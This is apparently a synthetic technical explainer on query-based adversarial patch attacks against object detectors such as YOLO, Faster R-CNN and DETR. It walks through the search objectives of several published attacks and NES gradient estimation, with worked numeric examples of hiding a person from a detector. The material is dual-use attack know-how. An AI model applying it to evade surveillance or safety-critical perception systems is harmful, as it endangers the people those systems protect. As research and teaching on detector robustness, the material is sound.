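# Query-based adversarial patch attacks on object detectors

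## Object detectors, adversarial patches and access by query

An object detector is a computer vision model that identifies and locates the objects in an image. Surveillance systems, robots and self-driving cars rely on such models. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, such as a printed square or a block of pixels added to an image, that causes errors in which the detector, for example, misses a pedestrian or labels a boat as a cat. An attacker with a copy of the model can work out the pattern from the model's internals. In a query-based attack, which doesn't require a copy, the attacker submits an image, reads the result, changes the patch and submits again.

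A query, or detector call, submits one image to the detector and returns one set of outputs. A candidate evaluation scores one version of the patch and can require many queries. For example, an attacker who tries each version on 50 photographs uses 50 queries per candidate.

### What a detector returns

Take a street photograph, 640 pixels wide and 480 high, with two people in it. One stands near the camera on the left, the other further off on the right, and between them is a shop window with a mannequin. A detector might return this list (the figures are invented):

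| Label | Confidence score | Box: left, top, right, bottom (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| person | 0.92 | 110, 100, 210, 400 |
| person | 0.80 | 280, 150, 330, 300 |
| person | 0.75 | 404, 120, 484, 360 |

The middle row is a mistake because its box surrounds the mannequin. The confidence score is the number the detector assigns to a box and its label. It is used to rank boxes, and boxes with a score of 0.92 are not necessarily right 92% of the time.

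Researchers judge a box by its intersection over union (IoU) with a box that a human annotator drew. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the annotator's box for the left-hand person runs from 100 to 200 across and from 100 to 400 down. It shares 90 × 300 = 27,000 square pixels with the returned box, and the two together cover 33,000, so the IoU is 0.82. A common rule counts a box as correct if the label is right and the IoU is at least 0.5.

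### From image to boxes

Detectors come in three broad designs. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) attacks one of each: a one-stage YOLO model, the two-stage Faster R-CNN and the transformer YOLOS. All three produce more candidate boxes than there are objects, but they remove the surplus in different ways.

A one-stage detector predicts boxes from pixels in a single pass. The original YOLO, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), lays a 7 × 7 grid over the image and predicts two boxes per cell, or 98 per image. Each box has four coordinates and a box confidence, which should match the box's IoU with a real object and be zero where there is none. Each cell also gives a probability for every class, assuming the cell contains an object. A box's final score for a class is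 the class probability multiplied by the box confidence. If the cell under the left-hand person gives "person" a probability of 0.95 and the box confidence is 0.97, the score is 0.92. A confidence threshold then discards low-scoring boxes, including nearly all those over pavement and sky in a street scene.

Duplicate boxes can score above the threshold. A large figure covers several cells, so a second box, ten pixels to the right of the first, might score 0.85. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes such duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others of that class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the next-highest remaining box. The two boxes here have an IoU of 0.82, so NMS deletes the lower-scoring one, though it may reappear if an attack lowers the other's score. Redmon and colleagues found that NMS added 2–3% to their accuracy measure.

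Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most YOLO detectors still depend on NMS, but that YOLOv10 and their own YOLO26 can run without it. Both train a second output branch to give a single box per object and use only that branch at run time, though YOLO26 keeps the older, dense branch as an option.

A two-stage detector first finds regions that might contain an object, then classifies them. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) places nine reference boxes, of three sizes and three shapes, at every position of a feature map, a coarse grid of values that a convolutional network computes from the image. A 1000 × 600 image has about 20,000 of these boxes. A small network corrects the position of each box and gives it an objectness score, an estimate of how likely it is to contain an object of any class. NMS with an IoU limit of 0.7 cuts these proposals to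 about 2,000, and at test time the best 300 or so go on to the second stage, which assigns classes and adjusts the boxes again. A second round of NMS and a confidence threshold produce the final list. The first round mostly reduces computation. In one of the paper's tests, 6,000 proposals without NMS gave a mean average precision of 55.2%, against 56.8% for 300 proposals with it. Someone who receives only the final list does not see the objectness scores.

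Transformer detectors are trained to avoid duplicate detections. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, which passes the feature map through an encoder that relates every part of the image to every other, and then through a decoder with 100 prediction slots. Each slot gives one box and either a class or "no object". Images in COCO, the photograph collection used in the paper, contain seven labelled objects on average, so most slots stay empty. In training, a matching algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one slot, and if another slot predicts the same object, that counts as an error. This makes NMS unnecessary. When Carion and colleagues added it anyway, it improved accuracy after the first decoder layer, where the slots have not yet exchanged information, but slightly lowered accuracy at the last layers because it deleted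 correct boxes. A user of DETR still needs a confidence threshold to decide which predictions to keep.

*You Only Look at One Sequence* (Fang, Liao et al., 2021) reduces this design to an encoder. Despite its name, the resulting detector, YOLOS, belongs with DETR. It cuts the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, appends 100 learnable "detection tokens" to the sequence, and makes one prediction from each token. Like DETR, it needs no NMS.

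Papers on DETR use "object queries" to mean the learned vectors behind the slots, not calls to the detector. *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026) uses "query" in the DETR sense. Its attack computes gradients on a local copy of DETR and then tries the finished patch on other models.

### Average precision, and what it can miss

Most papers measure damage by the fall in average precision (AP). AP for the class "person" is computed from a list of all the returned person boxes, ranked from highest to lowest score. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real people found so far.

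In the street photograph, the first box is correct, so precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. The second box is on the mannequin, so precision drops to 0.5. The third box is on the second person, which raises precision to 0.67 and recall to 1. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It is usually smoothed by taking, at each recall level, the highest precision at that point or further down the list, which gives an AP of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over classes. If the detector has an AP of 0.90 for cars, its mAP over people and cars is 0.87. A stronger attack results in lower AP and mAP. For example, a patch that removes the right-hand person from the list caps recall at 0.5, which lowers the AP for people to 0.50 and the mAP to 0.70.

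The result also depends on the IoU threshold. Carion and colleagues report an AP of 62.4 for one DETR model at a threshold of 0.5 and 44.2 at 0.75. Their headline figure of 42.0 is an average over a range of thresholds.

AP depends on how detections are ranked, so it can miss a drop in score that matters for an attack. Suppose the patch lowers the right-hand person's score from 0.75 to 0.30 without changing the order of the list. AP remains 0.83, but an alarm that ignores everything under 0.4 no longer responds to her. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, reported recall at a fixed threshold of 0.4 for their person-hiding patch, which is closer to what a camera's owner would want to know.

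### Patches, and what attackers want from them

Much of the research on fooling vision models concerns perturbations that may change every pixel, but only slightly. If x is the original image and x̂ the altered one, the attacker must keep ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, with ε small enough that people barely notice the change. A patch attack instead changes only a small region of the image, but the pixels there can take any value. A patch of 40 × 40 pixels covers about 0.5% of the street photograph.

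A patch is easy to see, but it can be made as a physical object. As Liu, Yang and colleagues point out in *DPATCH*, an attacker cannot change every pixel in the image from someone else's camera. The attacker can, however, hold up a printed patch. The patch need not touch the target object. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) separates patches that work from anywhere in the image, such as DPatch, from those that a person carries or wears.

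Patches made for image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture, do not necessarily work on object detectors. Liu and colleagues pasted Google's "toaster" patch, designed to make a classifier label any picture a toaster, into scenes for Faster R-CNN, and the detector still recognised the other objects. They argue that a patch built to change a classifier's single decision per image cannot disrupt the roughly 20,000 regions that Faster R-CNN evaluates.

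A universal patch has to work on many images. *Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023) defines the aim as maximising the detector's average error over a whole dataset with a single pattern. An image-specific patch, such as those built by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, has to fool the detector on only one picture, so the attacker can score each candidate with as few as one query and can also choose the best spot for that picture. A universal patch is the natural choice for someone who wants to print a pattern once and walk past cameras with it, but each candidate takes more queries to score.

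Attackers pursue three goals:

- **Hiding an object.** The person's row vanishes from the list.
- **Changing a label.** The box stays and its class is wrong. MohajerAnsari and colleagues show a boat, at a confidence of 0.91, that becomes a cat at 0.92 after they paste in a 60-pixel patch.
- **Creating a false object.** Liu and colleagues made a 20 × 20 patch that Faster R-CNN reported as a television with near-certainty. In the same images the real objects disappeared from the output, so one patch can serve two goals.

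An attack with one goal can also accidentally achieve another. Thys and colleagues wanted to hide people from YOLOv2, a later YOLO that gives every candidate box its own objectness and class scores. When they trained the patch to lower the score for "person", the detector tended to choose another class. One of the patches that also lowered objectness came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector classified it as one. Lowering objectness alone hid people best. On a test set of pedestrian photographs, recall at the 0.4 threshold was 26.46% with the patch that targeted objectness, 77.58% with the one that targeted the class score, and 39.31% with one trained on the product of the two. Recall without a patch is 100% by construction, because the same detector produced the "true" boxes. A square of random noise lowered recall to 87.14%, so part of any patch's effect comes from simply having something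 stuck on the person.

### What the attacker can see

That recipe needs the objectness score, and many attackers would never get it. How much they do get falls into four levels:

| Access | What the attacker obtains for the street photograph |
|---|---|
| Gradients | For every pixel of the patch, how a small change would move each score |
| Raw outputs before NMS | Every candidate box, with its scores for all classes and, in some designs, its objectness |
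| Final boxes with scores | The three rows of the list above |
| Boxes and labels only | The same rows without the score column |

Query-based patch attacks work mainly from the detector's final boxes and their confidence scores. They are score-based black-box attacks because they use these scores but not gradients or model parameters.

The label "black-box" does not reliably show which level of access a paper means. Lapid and colleagues define it as seeing only a model's inputs and outputs, as opposed to white-box access, where the attacker knows everything, and grey-box access, where the attacker knows part. "Outputs" could still mean the second level or the third. Their objective multiplies objectness by the probability of "person". In a YOLO-type detector that product is roughly the final score, so an attacker at the third level can read it from the list but cannot separate the two factors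 and target objectness alone, as Thys and colleagues did. Liu and colleagues also describe DPatch as black-box, but because they trained it with full access to one detector and then used it on another. This kind of attack, called a transfer attack, needs no queries to its target while the patch is being made.

Researchers study query attacks on classifiers in two settings. In the score-based setting, every call returns a probability for every class, or at least for the leading ones, so the attacker can see a slight improvement in a patch as a small change in the scores. In the label-only, or decision-based, setting, the attacker learns only the top class. In *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022) place a detector's final output between the two, because it contains only the boxes that survived NMS and, for each box, only the score of the top label.

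The detector's reporting threshold further limits what the attacker can learn. If the detector reports nothing below 0.25, an improving patch might lower the right-hand person's score from 0.75 to 0.60 to 0.31, and then the row disappears. After that, the attacker cannot distinguish a patch that would score 0.24 from one that would score 0.02. This is a small handicap for hiding an object, where a missing row is the aim, although the attacker cannot tell a narrow success from a safe one. It is a greater handicap for creating a false object, because the search starts below the threshold and the first improvements may not show at all.

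### From gradients to queries

The early patches against detectors were all trained with gradients. In 2018 Liu and colleagues trained DPatch by backpropagating the detector's error to the pixels of a 40 × 40 square. On a test set with 20 classes, it cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.10% to 2.90%. They report that YOLO's mAP fell from 65.7% to zero, but the class values in the same table average about 3.4%. A patch trained on YOLO cut Faster R-CNN's mAP to 1.72%, which suggested that patches transfer easily. A year later Thys and colleagues used the same kind of training on YOLOv2 to make a patch that, printed on a 40-centimetre board, hides the person holding it. They found that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. An attacker whose patch fails to transfer, and who has no gradients for the target, has to rely on the target's outputs. Query-only attacks on detectors followed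 in the early 2020s. Liang and colleagues presented theirs in 2022 as the first they knew of, although it makes only faint changes within rectangles and so is not strictly a patch attack. In 2023 Lapid and colleagues presented universal patches against person detection, and in 2026 MohajerAnsari and colleagues presented image-specific patches that grow only when a smaller patch stops making progress.

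## Turning returned boxes and scores into a search objective

To search for a better patch, the attacker tries two versions, keeps the more damaging one and builds the next version from it. This is simple against a classifier that returns a probability for every class, because the attacker can compare the probability of the correct class. A detector returns a list whose length can change with every call, and which patch is more damaging can depend on how that list is used. Suppose the detector finds both people in the street photograph with patch A, at 0.70 and 0.65, but only one of them with patch B, at 0.88. Patch A works better against an alarm that responds at 0.75, since neither of its scores is high enough to set it off. Patch B works better against a program that counts people at a threshold of 0.5, since the program misses one person.

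An attacker decides such cases in advance by choosing an objective function, or objective, that turns the whole list into one number. The number is called a loss when the attacker tries to lower it, and a reward or fitness when the attacker tries to raise it. For a universal patch, the attacker averages the number over all training photographs. Anything the number leaves out has no influence on which patch the search keeps, so an attacker with a poor objective can use thousands of queries improving the wrong thing.

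### The replacement-box problem

Liang and colleagues point out that lowering the score of the box the attacker wants to remove may not be enough, because NMS keeps only the highest-scoring of several overlapping boxes. Removing that box can expose another in almost the same place.

Take a photograph of one person. The detector's main box has a score of 0.90 and an IoU of 0.85 with the annotator's box. A neighbouring box, at 0.80 with an IoU of 0.70, overlaps the main box so much that NMS deletes it, and the attacker sees a single row. Two candidate patches have these effects:

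| | Main box | Neighbouring box | Row in the final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.90 | 0.80 | person, 0.90 (main box) |
| Candidate 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | person, 0.80 (neighbouring box) |
| Candidate 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | person, 0.55 (main box) |

Candidate 1 greatly lowers the main box's score but leaves the person almost as easy to find as before, because NMS now keeps the neighbouring box instead. Candidate 2 hides the person better, since an alarm set at 0.6 would miss the person with candidate 2 but not with candidate 1. Yet an attacker who tracks only the main box would keep candidate 1, because it lowers that box's score to 0.30, compared with 0.55 for candidate 2. An attacker who sees only the final list would misjudge candidate 1 even more, because the main box is missing from the list, so its score appears to be zero and the attack appears complete.

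Some papers guard against this in their definition of success. *ColorFD* (2026), which puts several patches on each target in remote-sensing images, counts a target as hidden if it disappears from the output or if every box of its class overlaps the true box by less than a set IoU. If even one box of that class reaches the threshold, the target does not count as hidden.

### The highest remaining score

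MohajerAnsari and colleagues avoid the problem by not asking which box is which. Their attack, PatchBandit, notes the class with the highest score in the clean image, t, and that score, s₀. After each call it looks for the highest score that any box labelled t still has, anywhere in the image:

c(t) = the largest score among the returned boxes labelled t, or 0 if there are none

reward = s₀ − c(t)

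If a neighbouring box replaces the main one, its score becomes the new maximum and the reward stays low. The formula needs only the labels and scores of the final list, which is the access that PatchBandit claims. (The step that chooses the patch's place also uses overlap with ground-truth boxes. No detector returns those, though an attacker could use the boxes from the clean image instead.)

The reward is the drop in the highest score for a class, whichever object that score belongs to. In the street photograph, the person boxes score 0.92 for the left-hand person, 0.80 for the mannequin and 0.75 for the right-hand person. Completely erasing the left-hand person gives a reward of only 0.92 − 0.80 = 0.12, because the mannequin's box then has the highest score. Erasing the right-hand person gives no reward. For a reward above 0.92 − 0.75 = 0.17, one patch has to weaken all three boxes. The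 objective therefore suits a photograph with one prominent object, but it's a poor guide for an attacker who wants to hide one person in a crowd.

It also counts a change of label as a full success. The boat that was relabeled as a cat no longer counts as a boat, and the cat's score of 0.92 does not enter the formula. In another example from the paper, a physical patch changed the detector's output from a bicycle with a score of 0.95 to a motorbike with a score of 0.36. That is enough to defeat a system that looks for bicycles, but the detector still reports an object.

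The reward also does not depend on the position of the box. MohajerAnsari and colleagues printed a patch and put it on several bottles. On one of them, YOLOv5 still reported a bottle with a score of 0.81 but drew the box in the wrong place. They list this among the detector's errors, but it would be a weak result under their own reward because the score had not fallen far from its value without the patch, which was above 0.90.

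PatchBandit's search objective can include a term that averages the score over changes of angle, scale or lighting, a technique known as expectation over transformation (EOT). Other optional terms penalise patches that are conspicuous or hard to print.

### Adding up the detections

Lapid and colleagues use a sum instead of a maximum. For every person the detector reports, they multiply the objectness by the probability of the class "person", and they add up the products:

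detection loss = Σ (objectness × probability of "person"), over all person detections

The printed formula also averages over the candidates in a round of the search. The search needs a separate value for each candidate, so the sum above is the part it can use.

A sum reflects partial progress that a maximum misses. In the street photograph it starts at about 0.92 + 0.80 + 0.75 = 2.47, and a patch that reduces the right-hand person's score from 0.75 to 0.45 lowers it by 0.30. But the sum doesn't show how the total is distributed. Two people at 0.45 each add up to 0.90, so the search would rank that result below a single person at 0.85, even though only the 0.85 box would trigger an alarm set at 0.5. Lapid and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by choosing photographs with one person in them, "to facilitate optimization".

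Their full objective has two more terms:

total loss = detection loss + 0.1 × total variation + λ × class loss

Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels of the patch differ, so a smooth patch has a low value. For each pixel, the attacker squares the differences from the next pixel down and the next pixel across, adds the squares and takes the square root. Total variation is the sum of these results over all pixels. The class loss comes from a separate image classifier and is low when the patch resembles a chosen kind of object. The attacker computes both terms from the patch itself, without querying the detector. They can still weaken the attack, because a natural-looking patch may score better than a more effective one. When Lapid and colleagues doubled λ from 0.1 to 0.2, the attack became weaker in five of eight otherwise matching runs and slightly stronger in the other three.

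Lapid and colleagues also compared searches that used objectness alone with searches that used the product of objectness and class probability. The product did better on Tiny-YOLOv3, a small and fast version of YOLO, and the two were similar on Tiny-YOLOv4. Thys and colleagues, who used gradients, had instead found that objectness alone hid people best. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that many later attacks also used objectness alone. Lapid and colleagues suspect that their own result depends on their settings and leave the question to further work.

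One weakness of the comparison is that it rests on loss curves from the search, not on the mAP the finished patches reached. If each curve shows its own loss, the product of objectness and person probability has an advantage from the start, since a detection with an objectness of 0.80 and a person probability of 0.90 counts as 0.80 in one curve and 0.72 in the other. Besides differing in their use of gradients, the two papers attacked different versions of YOLO. Thys and colleagues also lowered only the highest objectness in the image, while Lapid and colleagues added up all person detections. Neither experiment shows which objective an attacker with only queries should prefer.

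The formula takes objectness and class probability as separate inputs, but the final list of a YOLO-type detector contains only their approximate product. Many such attackers can therefore compute the main objective but not the version that uses objectness alone.

### Overlap above 0.90, margin below it

The two objectives above ignore where the boxes are. Liang and colleagues use both position and score in their Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack (PRFA). They define success as a condition on every pair of a returned box and a real object: either the IoU is below 0.5, or the label is wrong. The objective applies one rule to confident boxes and another to the rest. For each returned box and each real object of the same class, it adds

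- the IoU of the box and the object, if the box's score is at least 0.90
- λ × (score − runner-up), if the score is below 0.90

The runner-up is the box's highest score for any other class, and λ is a weight. The margin is the score minus the runner-up, and the label is about to change when the margin reaches zero. To lower the total, the search first tries to move a very confident box off the object. Once the confidence has dropped below 0.90, it tries to change the label.

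An earlier form of the objective compared every box with every object, regardless of class. Comparing only boxes and objects of the same class reduces the attacker's computing time but not the number of detector calls.

Computing the margin requires the runner-up's score, but the access that the paper describes gives only the top label's score for each box. Liang and colleagues ran their experiments on detectors from an open-source library, where an attacker could read all the class scores. Against a service that returned only the top score, an attacker could lower that score directly instead, but the search would have no information about how close a box is to changing its label.

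Under this rule, a patch also gets no credit for lowering a score from 0.99 to 0.91 without moving the box. The objective can even reward a patch for correcting the detector's mistake. In the street photograph, the detector reports the mannequin as a person at 0.80. Because that score is below 0.90, the formula adds the mannequin's margin once for each of the two real people. If class probabilities sum to one, as they do in PRFA's definition, the second-highest is at most 0.20, so the margin is at least 0.60. With λ = 1, a patch that made the mannequin's box disappear would improve the objective by at least 1.2 without hiding either real person.

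In PRFA's published comparisons, Liang and colleagues used this same objective for all five search methods, so the differences in results come from the searches and don't show whether the objective is a good one.

### Fewer true detections and more false ones

A later paper with the same first author rewards false boxes. Liang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection*, present an attack called GARSDC, which uses a genetic algorithm. They sort the returned boxes into true positives, which have the right label and an IoU above 0.5 with a real object, and false positives, which are all the others. With the signs rearranged for easier reading, the search lowers

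0.5 × (sum of the margins of the true positives) − 0.5 × (sum of the margins of the false positives)

A patch can improve this number by weakening a correct box, creating a false one, or making an existing false one more confident.

The argument for including false positives comes from the replacement-box problem. An attack that only removes true positives keeps exposing new ones, and Liang, Li and colleagues argue that false boxes can block them. This can happen through NMS. Suppose the patch produces a confident "person" box whose IoU with the real person is only 0.45 because it sits too far to one side. If this box also overlaps the hidden neighbouring box strongly, NMS deletes the neighbour, and no correct box is left. The detector's accuracy falls, but its output still contains a "person" box next to the real person, so an alarm would still go off.

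The paper tests the idea by putting the new objective into PRFA and leaving the search unchanged. With the new objective, mAP after the attack fell from 0.31 to 0.27 on GFL and from 0.31 to 0.28 on YOLOX, both one-stage detectors. The average number of queries hardly changed, rising from 3,571 to 3,604 on GFL and falling from 3,220 to 3,109 on YOLOX. This is the most direct evidence that the choice of objective matters in a query attack on detectors, though the gain is modest. The attack makes faint changes to the image instead of adding a patch, so the objective's benefit for patch attacks is an inference.

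Suppose that in the one-person photograph candidate 1 also creates two false boxes, each with a margin of 0.5. They lower its total by 0.5, enough to beat candidate 2, although the detector still reports the person at 0.80. Even mAP may not fall, because a false box affects AP only if it scores higher than some correct box of its class.

GARSDC alters the image one region at a time and judges each region with a local version of the objective, which multiplies the margin of every returned box by the IoU between that box and the altered region. A region that touches no returned box scores zero, and the search discards it. This saves effort if the pixels that matter lie inside the boxes. But *Out-of-the-box* (2025), which looks for the pixels that cause a detection, found that some of them are often outside the bounding box.

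Like PRFA, GARSDC needs the scores of other classes and the true position of every object. The class scores must come from the detector, but an attacker can draw the true boxes by hand or use the detector's output on the clean image as the true boxes.

### Scoring the two candidates

Each objective gives the candidates in the one-person photograph different values. A lower number means a stronger attack in every row:

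| What the attacker computes | No patch | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the main box only | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Highest remaining person score (PatchBandit) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Sum over the final list (Lapid and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 2 |
| The same sum before NMS | 1.70 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 2 |
| PRFA, with λ = 1 | 0.85 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.55 | 2 |
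| GARSDC | 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.05 to 0.28 | 2 |

PatchBandit's reward is the fall from the first column, so candidate 1 earns 0.10 and candidate 2 earns 0.35.

The margins are ranges because the runner-up's score is missing. When class probabilities sum to one, a box with a score of 0.80 has a runner-up between 0 and 0.20, so its margin is between 0.60 and 0.80. For a score of 0.55, the margin is between 0.10 and 0.55. These ranges do not overlap, so PRFA and GARSDC rank candidate 2 higher whatever the runner-up scores are. With closer scores, such as 0.60 and 0.55, the ranges would overlap, and the ranking could not be determined from the top scores alone.

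Summing the scores before NMS selects the right candidate, but only by a small margin. If candidate 1 had lowered the main box to 0.20 instead of 0.30, its sum would be 1.00 and it would be selected, even though the detector would still report the person at 0.80. The raw boxes give an attacker more information, but a plain sum of their scores can be more misleading than the single row in the final list.

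### Searching with positions and labels only

*An adversarial attack on DNN-based black-box object detectors* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) presents the Evaporate Attack, which uses only the positions and labels that the detector returns, not the scores. The paper reports a fooling rate of 84% on YOLOv3 and 48% on Faster R-CNN, counting an attack as successful only if it hides all objects. These rates use a strict criterion and are not comparable with a fall in mAP, which can be large even when most objects remain in the detector's output.

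The paper appeared in July 2020, so at least one attack that worked from a detector's output came before PRFA, which describes itself as, to its authors' knowledge, the first query-based black-box attack on object detectors. PRFA might still be the first to use the returned scores.

The one-person photograph shows how much harder the search becomes. Both candidates leave one person box, so counting boxes gives a tie. If the attacker instead measures the IoU between the returned box and the person, candidate 1 gets 0.70 and candidate 2 gets 0.85, so the attacker picks candidate 1 for the lower overlap. Candidate 2 has brought the detector much closer to missing the person, but the positions and labels don't show this.

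*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) had already described this difficulty for classifiers. It explains that a small change to the input usually leaves the label unchanged, so an attacker cannot use such changes to estimate a gradient. The paper instead gives the attack a real-valued objective that is usually continuous. The attack in *Out-of-the-box* also works from decisions instead of scores. It first finds a small set of pixels that is sufficient for the detection and then targets those pixels. The paper reports success on three detector architectures and for three attack goals, and it reports that finding these pixels first also improves attacks that use scores.

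### Flat stretches, jumps and uncertain matches

Score-based objectives also become flat once every relevant score is below the detector's reporting threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, PatchBandit records a score of 0 for a person at 0.24 and would accept the patch, even though its success rule requires a score of 0.10 or less. If the attacker is training a universal patch, each photograph stops contributing once the detector no longer reports the person in it, so the search does nothing to push that person's score further down. A slight change of light or angle could then make the detector report the person again.

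GARSDC's reward for false positives has the same limit, because a false box adds nothing to the reward until it appears in the returned list. If a service lets users set the threshold, lowering it recovers some of the lost information.

At other points, a tiny change in the patch makes the objective jump. Suppose NMS deletes boxes with an IoU above 0.5, and the main box and its neighbour shift slightly, so their IoU falls from 0.51 to 0.49. NMS now keeps the neighbour, which has a score of 0.80. The sum over the final list rises from 0.90 to 1.70, as if the patch had become much worse, while the highest remaining score stays at 0.90.

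PRFA's objective also jumps at a score of 0.90. A box with an IoU of 0.60 and a score of 0.91 contributes 0.60 to the objective. If the score falls to 0.89, the formula switches to the margin, which is at least 0.78, and with λ = 1 the total rises. A search that keeps only improvements would therefore reject a patch that lowered the detector's confidence. A smaller λ would avoid this particular rejection.

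In GARSDC, the jump is at an IoU of 0.5. A correct box with a margin of 0.60 adds 0.30 to the total at an IoU of 0.51, but at 0.49 it becomes a false positive and subtracts 0.30, even though the box has barely moved and the detector is just as confident. Liang, Li and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm partly because it does not need a continuous or differentiable objective. The algorithm will still favor candidates whose score improves because of the jump, which has little to do with hiding the object.

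Objectives that use positions also need a rule for matching returned boxes to objects. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) matches each object to the box of the same class with the highest IoU. It records that box's confidence, or zero if no such box exists, and treats confidence and IoU as two separate objectives. In the one-person photograph, candidate 2 is better on confidence (0.55 against 0.80), but candidate 1 is better on IoU (0.70 against 0.85). Keeping the objectives separate at least shows this conflict, which a weighted sum would hide.

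Matching by IoU can also select the wrong box. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* notes that the box with the highest IoU may have low objectness. For example, a box covering the lower four-fifths of a person might score 0.35, and another covering the upper three-fifths might score 0.85. Their IoU with each other is only 0.4, so both can survive NMS. An objective that follows the better-fitting box uses the 0.35 score, while the detector still reports the person at 0.85. The paper describes two attempts by others to combine the criteria. One picks a box by a weighted sum of objectness and IoU, then lowers only its objectness. The other, for remote-sensing images, builds its objective from the objectness score plus the highest IoU.

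Duplicate boxes raise the same question when the main box and its neighbour both appear in the list. The usual benchmark rule counts one of them as correct and the other as a false positive. GARSDC's printed definition requires only the right class and an IoU above 0.5 with exactly one object, and both boxes meet it. The neighbouring box, with a margin of at least 0.60, adds at least 0.30 to the objective under the printed definition and subtracts at least 0.30 under the benchmark rule.

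## Searching pixels with gradient estimates, random search and genetic algorithms

An objective lets the attacker compare two candidate patches, but the attacker still has to choose which patch to try next. A 40 × 40 pixel colour patch has 4,800 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, and guessing them all at random almost never gives a strong patch. The searches below therefore start from an initial pattern and improve it step by step. Most published tests of these searches on detectors spread faint changes over the image instead of building a patch, so they test the searches directly but provide only indirect evidence about patches.

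### Estimating a gradient from scores

Natural evolution strategies (NES) tries small random variations of the current patch and combines their scores into an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. The attacker then changes the patch in the opposite direction. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used NES against image classifiers in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*.

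Let x be the list of pixel values and F(x) the objective. NES works with the average of F over random variations of the patch:

J(x) = average of F(x + σδ)

Each entry of δ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the variations. Write θ for the varied patch x + σδ and π(θ|x) for its probability density. Then

J(x) = ∫ F(θ) π(θ|x) dθ

Only π depends on x, so differentiating with respect to x leaves F untouched:

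∇J(x) = ∫ F(θ) ∇π(θ|x) dθ

Since ∇π = π ∇log π, this is again an average over random variations:

∇J(x) = average of F(θ) ∇log π(θ|x)

For normally distributed noise, ∇log π(θ|x) is (θ − x)/σ², which equals δ/σ. With n variations, the estimate becomes

g = (1/σn) × Σ F(x + σδᵢ) δᵢ

The formula uses only the value of F for each variation, which the attacker can compute from the detector's output. It weights each noise pattern by its score.

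Ilyas and colleagues draw the noise in mirrored pairs, u and −u. A pair contributes

[F(x + σu) − F(x − σu)] / 2σ × u

Pairing removes a large source of error. If every variation scores about 0.80, the unpaired formula multiplies every noise pattern by about 0.80/σ, and these large terms cancel only after many samples. In a pair, they cancel immediately, leaving only the difference between the two scores.

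Take a patch with just two grey pixels, a person score of 0.80 and σ = 0.1. Near this patch, suppose the score falls by 0.04 when the first pixel rises by 0.1, and rises by 0.02 when the second pixel rises by 0.1. The true gradient is therefore (−0.4, 0.2), which the attacker doesn't know. The attacker draws u₁ = (1, 0.5) and u₂ = (0.5, −1.5) and makes four queries:

| Variation | Change to pixel 1 | Change to pixel 2 | Person score |
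|---|---|---|---|
| +u₁ | +0.10 | +0.05 | 0.77 |
| −u₁ | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.83 |
| +u₂ | +0.05 | −0.15 | 0.75 |
| −u₂ | −0.05 | +0.15 | 0.85 |

The first pair has weight (0.77 − 0.83)/0.2 = −0.3 and contributes −0.3 × (1, 0.5) = (−0.30, −0.15). The second has weight −0.5 and contributes (−0.25, 0.75). Their average is (−0.275, 0.30). The proportions are wrong, but both signs are right. Ilyas and colleagues use only the signs, moving every pixel a fixed step against the sign of its estimate and then clipping the result to the allowed range. With a step of 0.1, the first pixel goes up, the second goes down, and the score drops from 0.80 to 0.74.

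### Why the estimate gets noisier with more pixels

The first pair alone would have given the wrong sign for the second pixel. The score fell because pixel 1 became brighter, but pixel 2 also became brighter in that variation, and the formula assigns part of the fall to it. With more pixels, there are more such false assignments. If the objective is roughly linear over the range of the noise, one pair's estimate for pixel value i is

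gᵢuᵢ² + uᵢ × (sum of gⱼuⱼ over all other values j)

The first term averages to the true gᵢ and the second to zero, but the second has a variance equal to the sum of gⱼ² over all the other pixel values. With d pixel values and m pairs, the total mean squared error is (d + 1)/m times the squared length of the true gradient.

For a 40 × 40 colour patch and 50 pairs of queries (100 in total), the typical error in the estimated gradient is about 10 times as long as the gradient itself. If all 4,800 values matter equally, about 54% of the estimated signs are right. The patch still improves on average, because slightly more changes help than hurt, but each step gains little. Estimating the gradient is much harder when the attack covers the whole image, where Liang, Li and colleagues count more than two million values in their setting. With two million values, the same 100 queries give an error about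 200 times as long as the gradient, and 50.2% of the estimated signs are right.

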